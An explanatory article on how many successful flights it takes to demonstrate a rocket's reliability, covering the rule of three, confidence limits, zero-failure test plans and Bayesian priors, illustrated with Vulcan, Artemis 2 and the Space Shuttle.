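# How many successful flights it takes to demonstrate a launch vehicle's reliability

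## What it means to demonstrate that a rocket is reliable

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries satellites, cargo or people from the ground into space. A few types fly often, but many others have flown only a handful of times when a company with satellites to launch, an astronaut, or an official who must approve the flight has to decide whether to trust them. They all want to know how likely the next flight is to fail, given the number of flights so far and how many of them failed.

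Amazon lost 40 internet satellites on 15 November 2026 when a Vulcan rocket, the new heavy launcher from the American company United Launch Alliance, malfunctioned during its climb, according to CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026). It was Vulcan's fifth flight and first failed mission, according to BGR's *Amazon Lost 40 Leo Satellites During This Failed Rocket Launch* (2026), so a buyer who checked the rocket's record the day before would have found four successes and no failures.

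In March 2026, NASA was about to send four people around the Moon on Artemis 2, the second flight of its Space Launch System rocket. The first flight, without a crew, had gone well in 2022. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, reports that journalists repeatedly asked for a risk figure and officials declined to give one. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, did say that new rockets have succeeded on their first flights about half the time, and that a crewed programme that launches regularly might expect to fail about 1 time in 50 on its second or third launch. With three and a half years between its two flights, Artemis probably lay somewhere in between. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* described this as odds slightly better than a coin toss, but Honeycutt thought NASA was "in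 a much better position than that". His two failure rates, 1 in 2 and 1 in 50, differ by a factor of 25. Artemis 2 flew in April and its crew came home safely, but two successes in two flights narrow that range only a little.

### Failure probability and reliability

The quantity to estimate is the failure probability, p, which is the chance that a single flight fails. Reliability is the chance that it succeeds, or 1 − p. A rocket with a failure probability of 0.05 fails on average once in 20 flights and has a reliability of 95 percent. Failure probability is usually easier to think with. A rocket that is 99 percent reliable fails ten times as often as one that is 99.9 percent reliable, which is easier to see from their failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001.

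Nobody can read p off a rocket, so people estimate it, and they do so in two quite different ways. Predicted reliability comes from the design. Engineers break the vehicle down into engines, valves, computers and so on, find a failure rate for each part, and combine the rates according to which parts have backups. Demonstrated reliability comes from flying: it is the reliability that the flight record alone supports, at a stated level of confidence. (Engineers also use the phrase loosely for the plain share of flights that succeeded.)

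A rocket's predicted reliability can be far from its success rate in flight. Guarro (2018), in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics*, describes a retired vehicle with a predicted reliability of 0.9975, or one failure in 400 flights. Its actual success rate was 0.9487, or about one failure in 20. With an optional upper stage, the prediction was one failure in 68 and the outcome was one in 8. The gap also appears in Guarro's database of 597 missions since 1981, so a single unlucky rocket doesn't explain it. Of those missions, 37 failed, or about 1 in 16. Predictions for such vehicles typically ranged from 1 failure in 200 flights to 1 in 2,000, and even at 1 in 200, only about three of the 597 missions would have been expected to fail.

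The explanation is that the predictions cover only random breakdowns of parts that were designed and built correctly. Guarro finds no failure in the database with a random cause, and mistakes in design or production account for the overwhelming majority. The part failure rates also come mostly from handbooks based on cars and other ground equipment, which isn't exposed to the vibration, shock and heat of a launch. A predicted reliability is therefore in effect an estimate for a rocket with no mistakes in its design or production. Before the first flight there may be little else to go on, and Guarro accepts predictions as a starting point to be corrected with factory and flight data. But a buyer who sees "99.75 percent reliable" in a brochure needs to know whether that figure was predicted or demonstrated in flight.

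### What counts as a failure

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. In the definition that Guarro quotes from the US Air Force's launch-buying programme, a mission runs from the final command for liftoff until every payload is in its specified orbit and the rocket has completed its manoeuvres to avoid hitting or contaminating them. A rocket that leaves a satellite in the wrong orbit has therefore failed, even though it reached space. A rocket that blows up on the pad before the final command has not failed in this sense, because the mission had not begun. A rocket that malfunctions but still reaches the right orbit has succeeded, so Vulcan's second and fourth flights both count as successes. BGR reports that a nozzle on one of the rocket's solid-fuel boosters failed on each flight, but the payload still reached its intended orbit.

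When a rocket carries people, there are at least two kinds of failure to count, loss of the mission and loss of the crew. Apollo 13 lost only its mission, because it never landed on the Moon but its astronauts survived. An escape system that pulls a capsule away from a failing rocket can also save the crew when the mission is lost. A crew can also die after the vehicle has reached orbit, as happened with the Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft. NASA declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights ended in disasters that killed 14 astronauts in total. Challenger was lost 73 seconds after liftoff in 1986. Columbia reached orbit in 2003 but broke apart on its way home because of damage from the launch. The Shuttle's record therefore includes one catastrophe if we count deliveries to orbit, but two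 if we count crews.

NASA sets separate thresholds for loss of crew. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives the threshold for the first Artemis landings as 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown. Wall reports a threshold of 1 in 200 for a 210-day commercial mission to the International Space Station. NASA judges a mission's risk against these thresholds, but they are not based on a flight record, whereas Guarro's 1 in 16 is based on 597 missions. Honeycutt said NASA had worked on such assessments, "but I'm not sure we understand what they mean".

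### Flights as repeated trials

Estimating a rocket's failure probability p from its flight record requires a model of how failures occur. The standard model assumes that p is the same for every flight and that the result of one flight has no effect on another, as with repeated tosses of a weighted coin.

Under this model, the chance that n flights all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of exactly one failure in five flights, which is Vulcan's record, is 5 × p × (1 − p)⁴, where the 5 is there because any of the five flights could have been the failure. A rocket that fails on average once in 20 flights would produce this record about 20 percent of the time, and one that fails half the time would produce it about 16 percent of the time. The first is a fairly ordinary launcher and the second is close to unusable, but Vulcan's five flights hardly help to tell them apart.

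Real rockets do not quite fit this model. After the second nozzle failure, Vulcan stayed on the ground for nine months while United Launch Alliance and the booster's maker, Northrop Grumman, redesigned the part, so the fifth rocket differed from the fourth. This conflicts with the model in two ways, because p may have changed and the result of one flight affected the next. Rockets that share a flawed batch of components also have correlated outcomes. Guarro argues more generally that estimating a probability from trials requires repeating them under the same conditions, which is rarely possible for large, complex systems because their designs and the ways they are operated keep changing.

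The model is still the sensible place to start. It treats every past flight as fully relevant to the next one, which is generous to the record. If a short record supports only a weak conclusion on those terms, then admitting that the early flights used a different design does not make the record any stronger. (The newer design may well be better. But that is an argument about the engineering, and the count of flights does not establish it.)

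### What a confidence level means

Many failure probabilities could have produced the same flight record, so statisticians report an upper limit rather than a single value. This limit is the highest failure probability that the record does not rule out at a stated confidence level, often 95 percent.

If a rocket has flown ten times without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure probability, p, is about 26 percent. A rocket with a 26 percent failure probability would complete ten flights without a failure about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ is 0.049), and a less reliable rocket would do so less often. Anyone who concludes that p is below 26 percent whenever a rocket succeeds in all ten flights will therefore be wrong about a rocket that unreliable at most one time in 20. For longer runs without a failure, the rule of three gives a limit of approximately 3 divided by the number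 of flights.

The 95 percent describes the method. If the whole record could be repeated many times, the method would give limits that hold in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. It does not follow that there is a 95 percent chance that this rocket's failure probability is below 26 percent, as an invented case shows.

Suppose 1,024 rocket programmes each fly ten times, with a failure probability of one half on every flight. On average, one programme will have ten successes by luck and compute a 95 percent upper limit of 26 percent on its failure probability. About ten more will have a single failure and compute a limit of 39 percent. Those eleven limits are too low, but the other 1,013 are correct, so the method does better than its stated 95 percent. Yet the limit is wrong for every programme that had ten clean flights. Working out how likely it is that a particular rocket with a clean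 record is reliable requires some knowledge of how reliable rockets were before the flights began, which a confidence level does not include.

People also confuse the confidence level with the reliability, perhaps because both tend to be percentages in the nineties. Ten flights without a failure demonstrate a reliability of 74 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 93 percent at 50 percent confidence. Both figures are correct, so a demonstrated reliability means very little without its confidence level. The confidence level also does not cover doubts about the model itself, which assumes that the rockets are identical. If the rocket has changed since its early flights, the 95 percent confidence applies to a hypothetical series of identical rockets rather than to the ones that flew.

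### How often airliners and rockets fail

The airline figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. IATA (2026) defines accidents broadly, including damage that costs more than $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's hull reserve value to repair, whichever is lower. Tail strikes and landing gear problems were among the most common accidents in 2025, so the fatal accident rate is the better guide to the risk of dying.

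Two counts of rocket launches are useful. *Satellite statistics*, which the astronomer Jonathan McDowell maintains on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists every attempt to reach orbit since the beginning of the space age. *An Assessment of Launch Failures from 1989*, a presentation by the reliability analysts Dinkel and Hark (2017), covers a shorter period but applies a stricter test. It counts a launch as a failure if it leaves a spacecraft in the wrong orbit and so ruins its mission or shortens its working life.

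| What the source counts | Record | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal airline accidents, 2021–2025 | about 6 a year | 1 in 5.6 million flights | IATA |
| All airline accidents, 2025 | 51 in 38.7 million flights | 1 in 760,000 (1.32 per million) | IATA |
| Launches that did not reach orbit, 2025 | 8 in 329 | 1 in 41 | Jonathan's Space Pages |
| Launches that did not reach orbit, all years | 403 in 7,390 | 1 in 18 | Jonathan's Space Pages |
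| Failed launches, wrong orbits included, 1989 to October 2017 | 142 in 2,309 | 1 in 16 | Dinkel and Hark |

Rockets have improved more than some analysts expected. Dinkel and Hark forecast that the worldwide failure rate would not get better than 1 in 25 by 2030. The 2025 rate is already better than that, but part of the gap may come from how failure is defined, since McDowell's tally of launches that reached orbit includes some that left their payloads in a useless one. If there were five such launches in 2025, counting them as failures would bring the rate back to about 1 in 25. The number of attempts also depends on the definition, though the difference is too small to change the rate much. Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026) explains that McDowell's 329 attempts include three near-orbital tests of SpaceX's Starship, while AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power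 Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) cites another count of 324 that omits Starship's test flights.

This worldwide average is not the failure probability of any particular rocket. SpaceX's Falcon 9 alone accounted for half of the 2025 attempts. By McDowell's figures, 2 of 181 American launches failed to reach orbit that year, compared with 6 of 148 launches by all other countries, or about 1 in 25.

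By any of these figures, rocket flight is far riskier than airline flight. NASA's threshold of 1 in 200 for a space station mission is one of the lowest it applies to a crew, yet it is about 28,000 times the rate at which airline flights end in a fatal accident. Airlines also provide far more evidence, since they make as many flights in two hours as all the world's rockets have made toward orbit since 1957. An airline association can therefore measure a failure rate of one in several million simply by counting accidents.

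## What a run of successes shows by itself

Airline accident rates can be estimated by counting accidents, but this method doesn't work for a rocket that has never failed. Zero failures in ten flights would give a failure probability of zero, which is implausible. The ten successes are still some evidence of reliability, because a very unreliable rocket would probably have failed at least once.

### Where the rule of three comes from

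In the repeated-trials model, n flights in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 flights, the hundredth root of 0.05 is 0.9705, so the upper limit on the failure probability is just under 3 percent. In *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, Scholz (2007) derives this limit as a special case of the "exact" limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is exact because it uses the true probability of each number of failures instead of a bell-curve approximation. The textbook bell-curve formula does not work for a record with no failures, because it calculates the margin of error from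 the observed failure rate. Both the margin and the upper limit are then zero, even after a single flight.

The rule of three comes from taking natural logarithms of the first equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. The expected number of failures in n flights is n × p, so a rocket with p at this limit would be expected to have failed about three times, and its lack of failures would be due to luck.

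*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) made the rule known in medicine. The result is older, since *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) cites a 1981 article by Louis for it. Like the rocket buyer, a surgeon who has never lost a patient wants to use a record without failures to estimate the risk of the next operation.

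Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. Yet the upper limits on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 in the largest series to 12 in 100 in the smallest, a limit that corresponds to about 25 patients. One report had recommended keyhole surgery as the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements premature or even irresponsible if based on a single series.

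The limits for rockets are just as loose:

| Flights, all successful | 3/n | 95 percent upper limit | 50 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% | 16% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 7% |
| 14 | 21% | 19% | 5% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Vulcan's whole record before it failed in November was four successes, and one NASA rule requires 14 in a row. The shortcut 3/n always overestimates the upper limit on the failure rate. The error is small at 20 flights, where the shortcut gives 15 percent and the exact limit is 14 percent (Eypasch and colleagues), but at four flights the shortcut gives 75 percent and the exact limit is 52.7 percent. For short runs, Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023), in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, recommend e^(−3/n) as the lower limit on reliability. At four flights,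 this puts the upper limit on failure at 52.8 percent.

The upper limit on p depends heavily on the confidence level, as the last column of the table shows. A standard from ASTM, an American standards organisation, lists 99, 95, 90 and 63.2 percent as common choices. After 100 clean flights, these give upper limits of 4.5, 3.0, 2.3 and 1.0 percent. The 63.2 percent level replaces the 3 in the rule with a 1. Scholz points out that this is also roughly the confidence level of a common estimate of p, 1/(n + 1), which assumes that the next trial will fail. That estimate is only about a third of the 95 percent limit, so it is less cautious than it sounds.

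Test results can support an ambitious reliability claim if the confidence level is low enough. A manual from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society gives an example in which the results support an average of at least 150 hours between failures, but with only 4 percent confidence.

Published limits also differ because some people report a two-sided range, which assigns half of the 5 percent error to the possibility that p lies below the range. That raises the 3 to about 3.7, so reaching the same upper limit takes 23 percent more flights. Scholz prefers the one-sided limit for rare failures because the concern is that p is too high.

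### How many flights a target takes

The same equation can be solved for the number of flights. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, give the general form, in which c is the confidence level:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 1 in 20 at 95 percent confidence this gives 58.4, which has to be rounded up to 59. An engineer who needs to demonstrate that target can then plan a zero-failure test, in which the rocket passes if it flies 59 times without failing. A test plan can also allow some failures in exchange for more flights:

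| Failure probability to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 | about 630,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

At its 2025 pace, Falcon 9 could complete 299 flights in a little under two years. All the world's rockets together would need nine years to complete 3,000. A target of one failure in 100,000 flights would take about 40 times as many flights as the orbital launches attempted since 1957, and all of those new flights would have to succeed.

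Aviation has a similar problem with its most demanding targets. Scholz says aircraft makers often have to show a risk of no more than one in a billion departures. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion clean flights, or nearly 80 years of airline traffic at the 2025 rate. He calls direct demonstration "difficult if not impossible" and says engineers usually multiply larger risks that they can verify, such as the failure risk of each engine on a twin-engine plane.

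The columns for one and two failures come from a longer version of the same equation. With one failure, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one comes to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For long records, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. A single failure in 100 flights raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 3.0 to 4.7 percent, and bringing it back to 3 percent takes more than 50 further successes. Vulcan's record is too short for the approximation, but the exact limit rose from 53 percent after four successes to 66 percent after the fifth flight failed.

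Failures make the estimate more precise. After 20 failures the numerator is about 29, so the upper limit is 45 percent above the observed failure rate. After two failures the limit is more than three times the observed rate. With no failures the observed rate is zero, so comparing the limit with it isn't useful.

A company has to set the number of allowed failures before the flights begin. Suppose it plans a 299-flight test with no failures, has one, and then extends the test to 473 flights because the table allows one failure at that length. A rocket that fails 1 time in 100 would pass at either 299 or 473 flights about 7.6 percent of the time, so the confidence is below 95 percent even though the company followed a row of the table at each step.

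### Good rockets that fail and poor ones that pass

A demonstration test may lead the customer to accept a bad rocket or reject a good one. SARS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans* calls the first the customer's risk and the second the supplier's risk, and notes that eliminating both would take an infinitely long test.

The confidence level limits only the customer's risk, which is the chance of accepting an unreliable rocket, and it does so only at the failure probability the test is meant to rule out. A rocket that fails 1 time in 100 has a 37 percent chance of 100 straight successes, so 100 successful flights are weak evidence that a rocket is better than that. A rocket that fails 1 time in 20 has a 49 percent chance of 14 straight successes.

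The supplier's risk is often much larger. By design, the 299-flight test for a target failure probability of 1 in 100 has a 95 percent chance of rejecting a rocket that only just meets the target. A rocket twice as good, which fails 1 time in 200, still has only a 22 percent chance of passing. To have an even chance, a rocket needs a failure probability of about 1 in 430. For a 90 percent chance, it needs about 1 in 2,800, which is 28 times better than the target.

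This is why *Statistical Methods in Reliability*, a page from the statistical software maker JMP, describes zero-failure tests as attractive when the true reliability is much better than the one to be demonstrated. These tests need the fewest trials, but a product that is good but not much better than required will often fail them. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. A rocket that fails once in 1,000 flights has a 74 percent chance of passing the 299-flight test, which allows no failures, and a 97 percent chance of passing the 628-flight test, which allows two. However, the longer test takes 329 more launches, as many as the whole world attempted in 2025.

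Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a rocket is unreliable. A rocket with one failure in its first 50 flights has not yet shown that it meets the 1 in 20 target, but its true failure probability could well be 1 in 100.

### Streaks, restarts and shared faults

All of these numbers are valid only if the flights were chosen without regard to their outcomes. Launch companies often advertise their longest run of consecutive successes, which doesn't meet this condition.

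A rocket that fails 1 time in 10 has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding on all of its next 29 flights, so 29 flights without a failure would rule out a failure probability of 1 in 10 if the number of flights was set in advance. But if the rocket flies 200 times, it has about a 63 percent chance of having a streak of at least 29 successes. It will probably also have failed about 20 times by then, so a buyer who counts only the streak, instead of the whole record, will compute an upper limit on the failure probability that is too low.

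The same thing can happen when people adjust a system after seeing the results. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tested software that estimates shoppers' ages to help shops refuse age-restricted sales to children. They set the software's threshold after the test, just high enough to catch every under-age person in the sample. Any software would pass if its threshold were chosen this way, and they acknowledge that choosing it afterwards can make the software look more reliable than it is.

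Restarting the count after each failure has the same effect as picking the best streak. If a company can restart as often as it likes, a rocket that fails 1 time in 10 is certain to reach 29 successes in a row eventually, on average after about 200 flights.

There can be a good reason to restart. If engineers find the cause of a failure and redesign the part, the old failure may say little about the new rocket. But then the old successes have to go too, at least for a count that relies on flights alone. Someone who sets Vulcan's failed fifth flight aside because of a later redesign cannot keep the four successes and claim an upper limit of 53 percent. The redesigned rocket starts with no flights and no limit. (Most engineers would give the earlier flights some credit, and reasonably so, but how much is a judgment about the design.)

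The upper limit on the probability of failure can also depend on why the count stopped. Scholz works out the limit for a count that runs until a fixed number of failures has occurred. If an analyst had decided in advance to assess Vulcan after five flights, the 95 percent upper limit would be 66 percent. If the plan was to wait for the first failure, the same five flights give a limit of 53 percent, because a failure was bound to come and only the four successes before it are informative. Launch programmes rarely state any such plan, so the higher limit is safer to quote.

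Shared faults are harder to deal with because they can go undetected in a clean record. Suppose 100 successful rockets came from five production batches, and a bad batch of seals would destroy every rocket built with it. For this fault, the record amounts to five trials, and the upper limit on the chance that the next batch is bad is 45 percent. Or suppose a valve sticks only in freezing weather and all 100 launches took place in warm weather. The record then provides no evidence of how the valve performs in the cold, and the 3 percent limit applies only to launches in similar weather.

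When failures are frequent enough, analysts can check whether the trials look independent. Eight large studs held the Space Shuttle's boosters to the launch pad and were supposed to drop free at liftoff, but they sometimes stuck. Scholz counted 25 stuck studs in 114 liftoffs and calculated how they should be spread if each stud stuck independently with the same probability. He expected about 91 liftoffs with none, 21 with one and 2 with two. The actual numbers were 91, 21 and 2, so he had no reason to doubt the assumption. Analysts can't make this check on a record with no failures, which is where people most want to use the rule of three, because there are no failures to examine for clustering.

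The count of successes also depends on how thoroughly people looked for failures. When a drug trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients and for how long. With rockets, the cases to look for are flights that reached the wrong orbit but are counted as successes in some tallies.

### A limit is not an estimate

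A short run of successes is good evidence that a rocket is not very unreliable. A rocket that fails 1 time in 3 has about a 0.3 percent chance of succeeding fourteen times in a row. The same run is much less useful for distinguishing a rocket that fails 1 time in 20 from one that fails 1 time in 200, which is usually the distinction an insurer or an astronaut cares about.

The upper limit is the only number above zero that the flight record provides, but using it as the rocket's failure probability is pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine such limits. Suppose a two-stage rocket has flown 100 times without failing. Each stage has an upper limit of 3 percent, and adding them gives 6 percent for the whole rocket, although the limit calculated directly from the rocket's 100 flights is 3 percent. Dividing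 the same rocket into ten systems and adding their limits would give 30 percent.

Winkler and colleagues show how the mistake can distort a decision, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 1.8 percent, 12 times the known risk of the old one. A doctor who took that limit as the actual risk would reject the new agent even though no patient had reacted to it. A doctor who instead used the value that best fits the data, zero, would switch at once.

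The absence of reactions in 167 patients rules out, at 95 percent confidence, a reaction rate above 1.8 percent. Showing from the record alone that the new agent is safer than the old one would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction. A doctor who has to choose before then needs an estimate between zero and 1.8 percent, and Winkler and colleagues get one by combining the record with what was already known about the old agent.

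## What changes when prior knowledge is counted

A company about to put a satellite on a rocket with eight successes and no failures usually knows more about the rocket than its flight record. It may know who built the engines, how the ground tests went and how other new rockets have performed. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such knowledge with the flight record.

Suppose new rockets come in only two kinds, sound ones that fail 1 time in 50 and flawed ones that fail 1 time in 4, and a company thinks the two equally likely before the first flight. A sound rocket has an 85 percent chance of eight straight successes, and a flawed one has a 10 percent chance. After eight successes, the odds that the rocket is sound are 85 to 10, a probability of 89 percent. A more sceptical company that started with a 10 percent probability that the rocket was sound would end at 49 percent. Both calculations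 are correct, and the results differ only because the companies started with different priors.

Unlike a confidence level, a posterior is a probability about this particular rocket. But someone has to choose the prior, and when the record has no failures, that choice can affect the posterior more than the flights do.

### Updating a Beta prior

A realistic prior spreads belief over every possible failure probability p from 0 to 1. Reliability engineers often use the Beta distribution, whose height at p is proportional to

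p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

where a and b are positive numbers that the analyst chooses. Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, a tutorial for reliability engineers, explains why it is convenient: the posterior is another Beta distribution. The chance of n straight successes is (1 − p)ⁿ, and multiplying by it only adds n to the second exponent. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior, and its mean is

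a / (a + b + n)

Each failure would add 1 to *a*. Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials, so *a* + *b* measures how firmly the prior belief is held.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of p as equally likely. After eight successes it gives a mean failure probability of 1/(1 + 1 + 8), or 1 in 10. The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is Beta(½, ½), and it gives 1 in 18. Its curve is U-shaped, with 6 percent of the belief on rockets that fail less than once in 100 flights, where the uniform prior has 1 percent. (It has another 6 percent on rockets that fail more than 99 times in 100, but a single success all but eliminates those.)

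| Prior | Mean before any flight | After 8 successes | After 80 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 82 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 162 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 100 |
| Beta(5, 95) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 36 |

The last two priors start from the same estimate, but Beta(5, 95) is equivalent to data from 100 imaginary flights, so eight real flights barely change its estimate.

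As successful flights accumulate without a failure, the failure probabilities estimated with Laplace's uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior both fall, but the uniform prior's estimate stays close to twice the other. This is because n appears only in the denominator of the formula and the whole numerator comes from the prior. A failure brings the two estimates much closer together. After Vulcan's four successes, the uniform prior gave 17 percent and the Jeffreys prior 10 percent. After the fifth flight failed, they gave 29 and 25 percent.

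### Forecasting the next run

A company with one satellite to launch cares most about the chance that the next flight succeeds. Under the uniform prior, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n flights, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. After eight successes in eight flights, the chance is 9 in 10.

A company with several satellites needs the chance that the next m flights all succeed. This is the average of (1 − p)^m over the posterior, which for the uniform prior is a ratio of two integrals from 0 to 1:

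∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The second expression follows because the integral of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1). After eight successes, the chance of eight more in a row is 9/17, or 53 percent. The chance of nine more is exactly one half, and the chance of 100 more is only 8 percent. In general, a vehicle that has never failed has about an even chance of flying as many times again without a failure.

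The chance that the next eight flights all succeed is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 and so on up to 16/17, which simplifies to 9/17, or about 53 percent. The factors rise because each further success would be evidence that the rocket is more reliable than it looked. Raising 9/10 to the eighth power leaves out that evidence and gives 43 percent, which is too low.

The even chance assumes a uniform prior, and other priors give different forecasts. The Jeffreys prior puts the chance of eight more successes at 71 percent, and Beta(1, 19) puts it at 77 percent. When Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the Sun will rise tomorrow, he noted that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more certain than the rule implies.

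### Which prior to use when nothing has failed

Statisticians call the uniform and Jeffreys priors uninformative because they are meant to let the data determine the result. Winkler and colleagues suggest that analysts choose these priors to keep personal opinion out of the conclusion, which is understandable when a manufacturer and a regulator have to agree on a number.

Several papers defend the uniform prior for records without failures. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen examined such records in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), and their *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) supports the uniform prior over other uninformative priors. Tuyl's *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for trials with more than two possible outcomes. One attraction of the uniform prior is that it nearly reproduces the rule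 of three. Its 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability after n successes equals the ordinary limit after n + 1, so eight successful flights give a limit of 28 percent instead of 31.

Geisser (1984), in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials*, argues that an impartial person should first decide what results to expect from the trials, then derive the prior on p from those expectations. He uses this argument to support the uniform prior, which corresponds to treating every number of failures in ten flights, from none to ten, as equally likely.

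There is good reason to reject a prior that makes ten failures in ten rocket flights as likely as none, because nobody who buys a launch believes that. Winkler and colleagues object to all symmetrical priors on the same grounds, since these put half their probability on failure probabilities above 50 percent. They also show that the priors disagree too much to count as objective. After ten trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability ranges from almost zero to 24 percent, depending on the symmetrical prior chosen. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, finds that the conventional choices pull the answer towards the edge or the middle of the range, most strongly when there are few events.

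The epidemiologist Sander Greenland goes further in comments that Gelman (2008) published. He thinks the ordinary confidence limit already provides an uninformative analysis for anyone who wants one, and that a Bayesian analysis is worth doing only with priors developed from the context.

Winkler and colleagues show what this means for the new contrast agent, which had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The old agent's risk was 0.15 percent. With a uniform prior, the new agent's mean risk is 0.59 percent, so a doctor would reject it as about four times as risky. Winkler and colleagues instead took 0.15 percent as the prior mean and assumed a 95 percent chance that the risk was below 0.75 percent. A Beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits these two judgments. After the 167 patients, it gives a mean risk of 0.022 percent, about a seventh of the old agent's.

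That answer is more sensible, but it depends heavily on an assumption that came from the Beta shape and not from any doctor. The fitted curve also implies a better than even chance that the new agent's risk is below 1 in 500 million, which is why so few patients could cut the estimate by a factor of seven. With the same mean and the weight of 5,000 patients instead of 28, the estimate would have stayed at about 0.15 percent. Winkler and colleagues varied the weight over this range, and the 95 percent limit never rose above 0.4 percent, so the improvement on the rule of three's 1.8 percent holds across that range. The estimate of how much better the new agent is than the old one, however, depends on the prior.

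Overestimating a rate can make a real danger look less likely, although defenders of the rule of three can argue that in matters of safety it is better to err on the high side. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's own newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit for the false-alarm rate, her estimated chance of having the disorder was slightly under 2 percent. Using their full prior and the record, it was 5.3 percent. The supposedly conservative limit made the disorder look less likely because the higher the false-alarm rate, the more likely it is that a positive result is false. Launch controllers would make the same error if they overestimated the false-alarm rate of a sensor that had just reported a leak.

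### Taking the worst prior that fits

Researchers in software reliability have developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe that an engineer can rarely justify a whole prior curve but can often defend one statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000". Of the infinitely many priors that agree with that statement, the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim under assessment, and reports the result for that prior.

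Suppose the claim is that p is at most 1 in 1,000 and the system then succeeds 1,000 times in a row. The worst prior turns out to have only two points. It puts the favourable 90 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the least impressive value that the statement allows. It puts the other 10 percent just above 1 in 1,000, where a system violates the claim but is hardest to catch. (Had that 10 percent been at 1 in 2, a few successes would have eliminated it.) From there it is the calculation for sound and flawed rockets again:

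0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037) = 0.957

The engineer's confidence is now about 96 percent, and every other prior consistent with the 90 percent statement would give at least as much.

The same formula applies to a launch programme. An engineer who is 90 percent confident that a rocket fails at most 1 time in 100 needs 19 flights without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it fails at most 1 time in 20. Using the flight record alone, the engineer would need 59. With only 10 percent prior confidence, the number rises to 125, so under this method a weak prior belief requires more flights than no prior belief. Zhao and colleagues find the same effect for driverless cars.

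Without an assumed shape for the prior, no number of successful flights will support a claim stronger than the starting statement. If the engineer has said only that p is probably at most 1 in 100, the worst prior puts all of that belief at exactly 1 in 100, so even a million successes would not justify a claim of 1 in 200.

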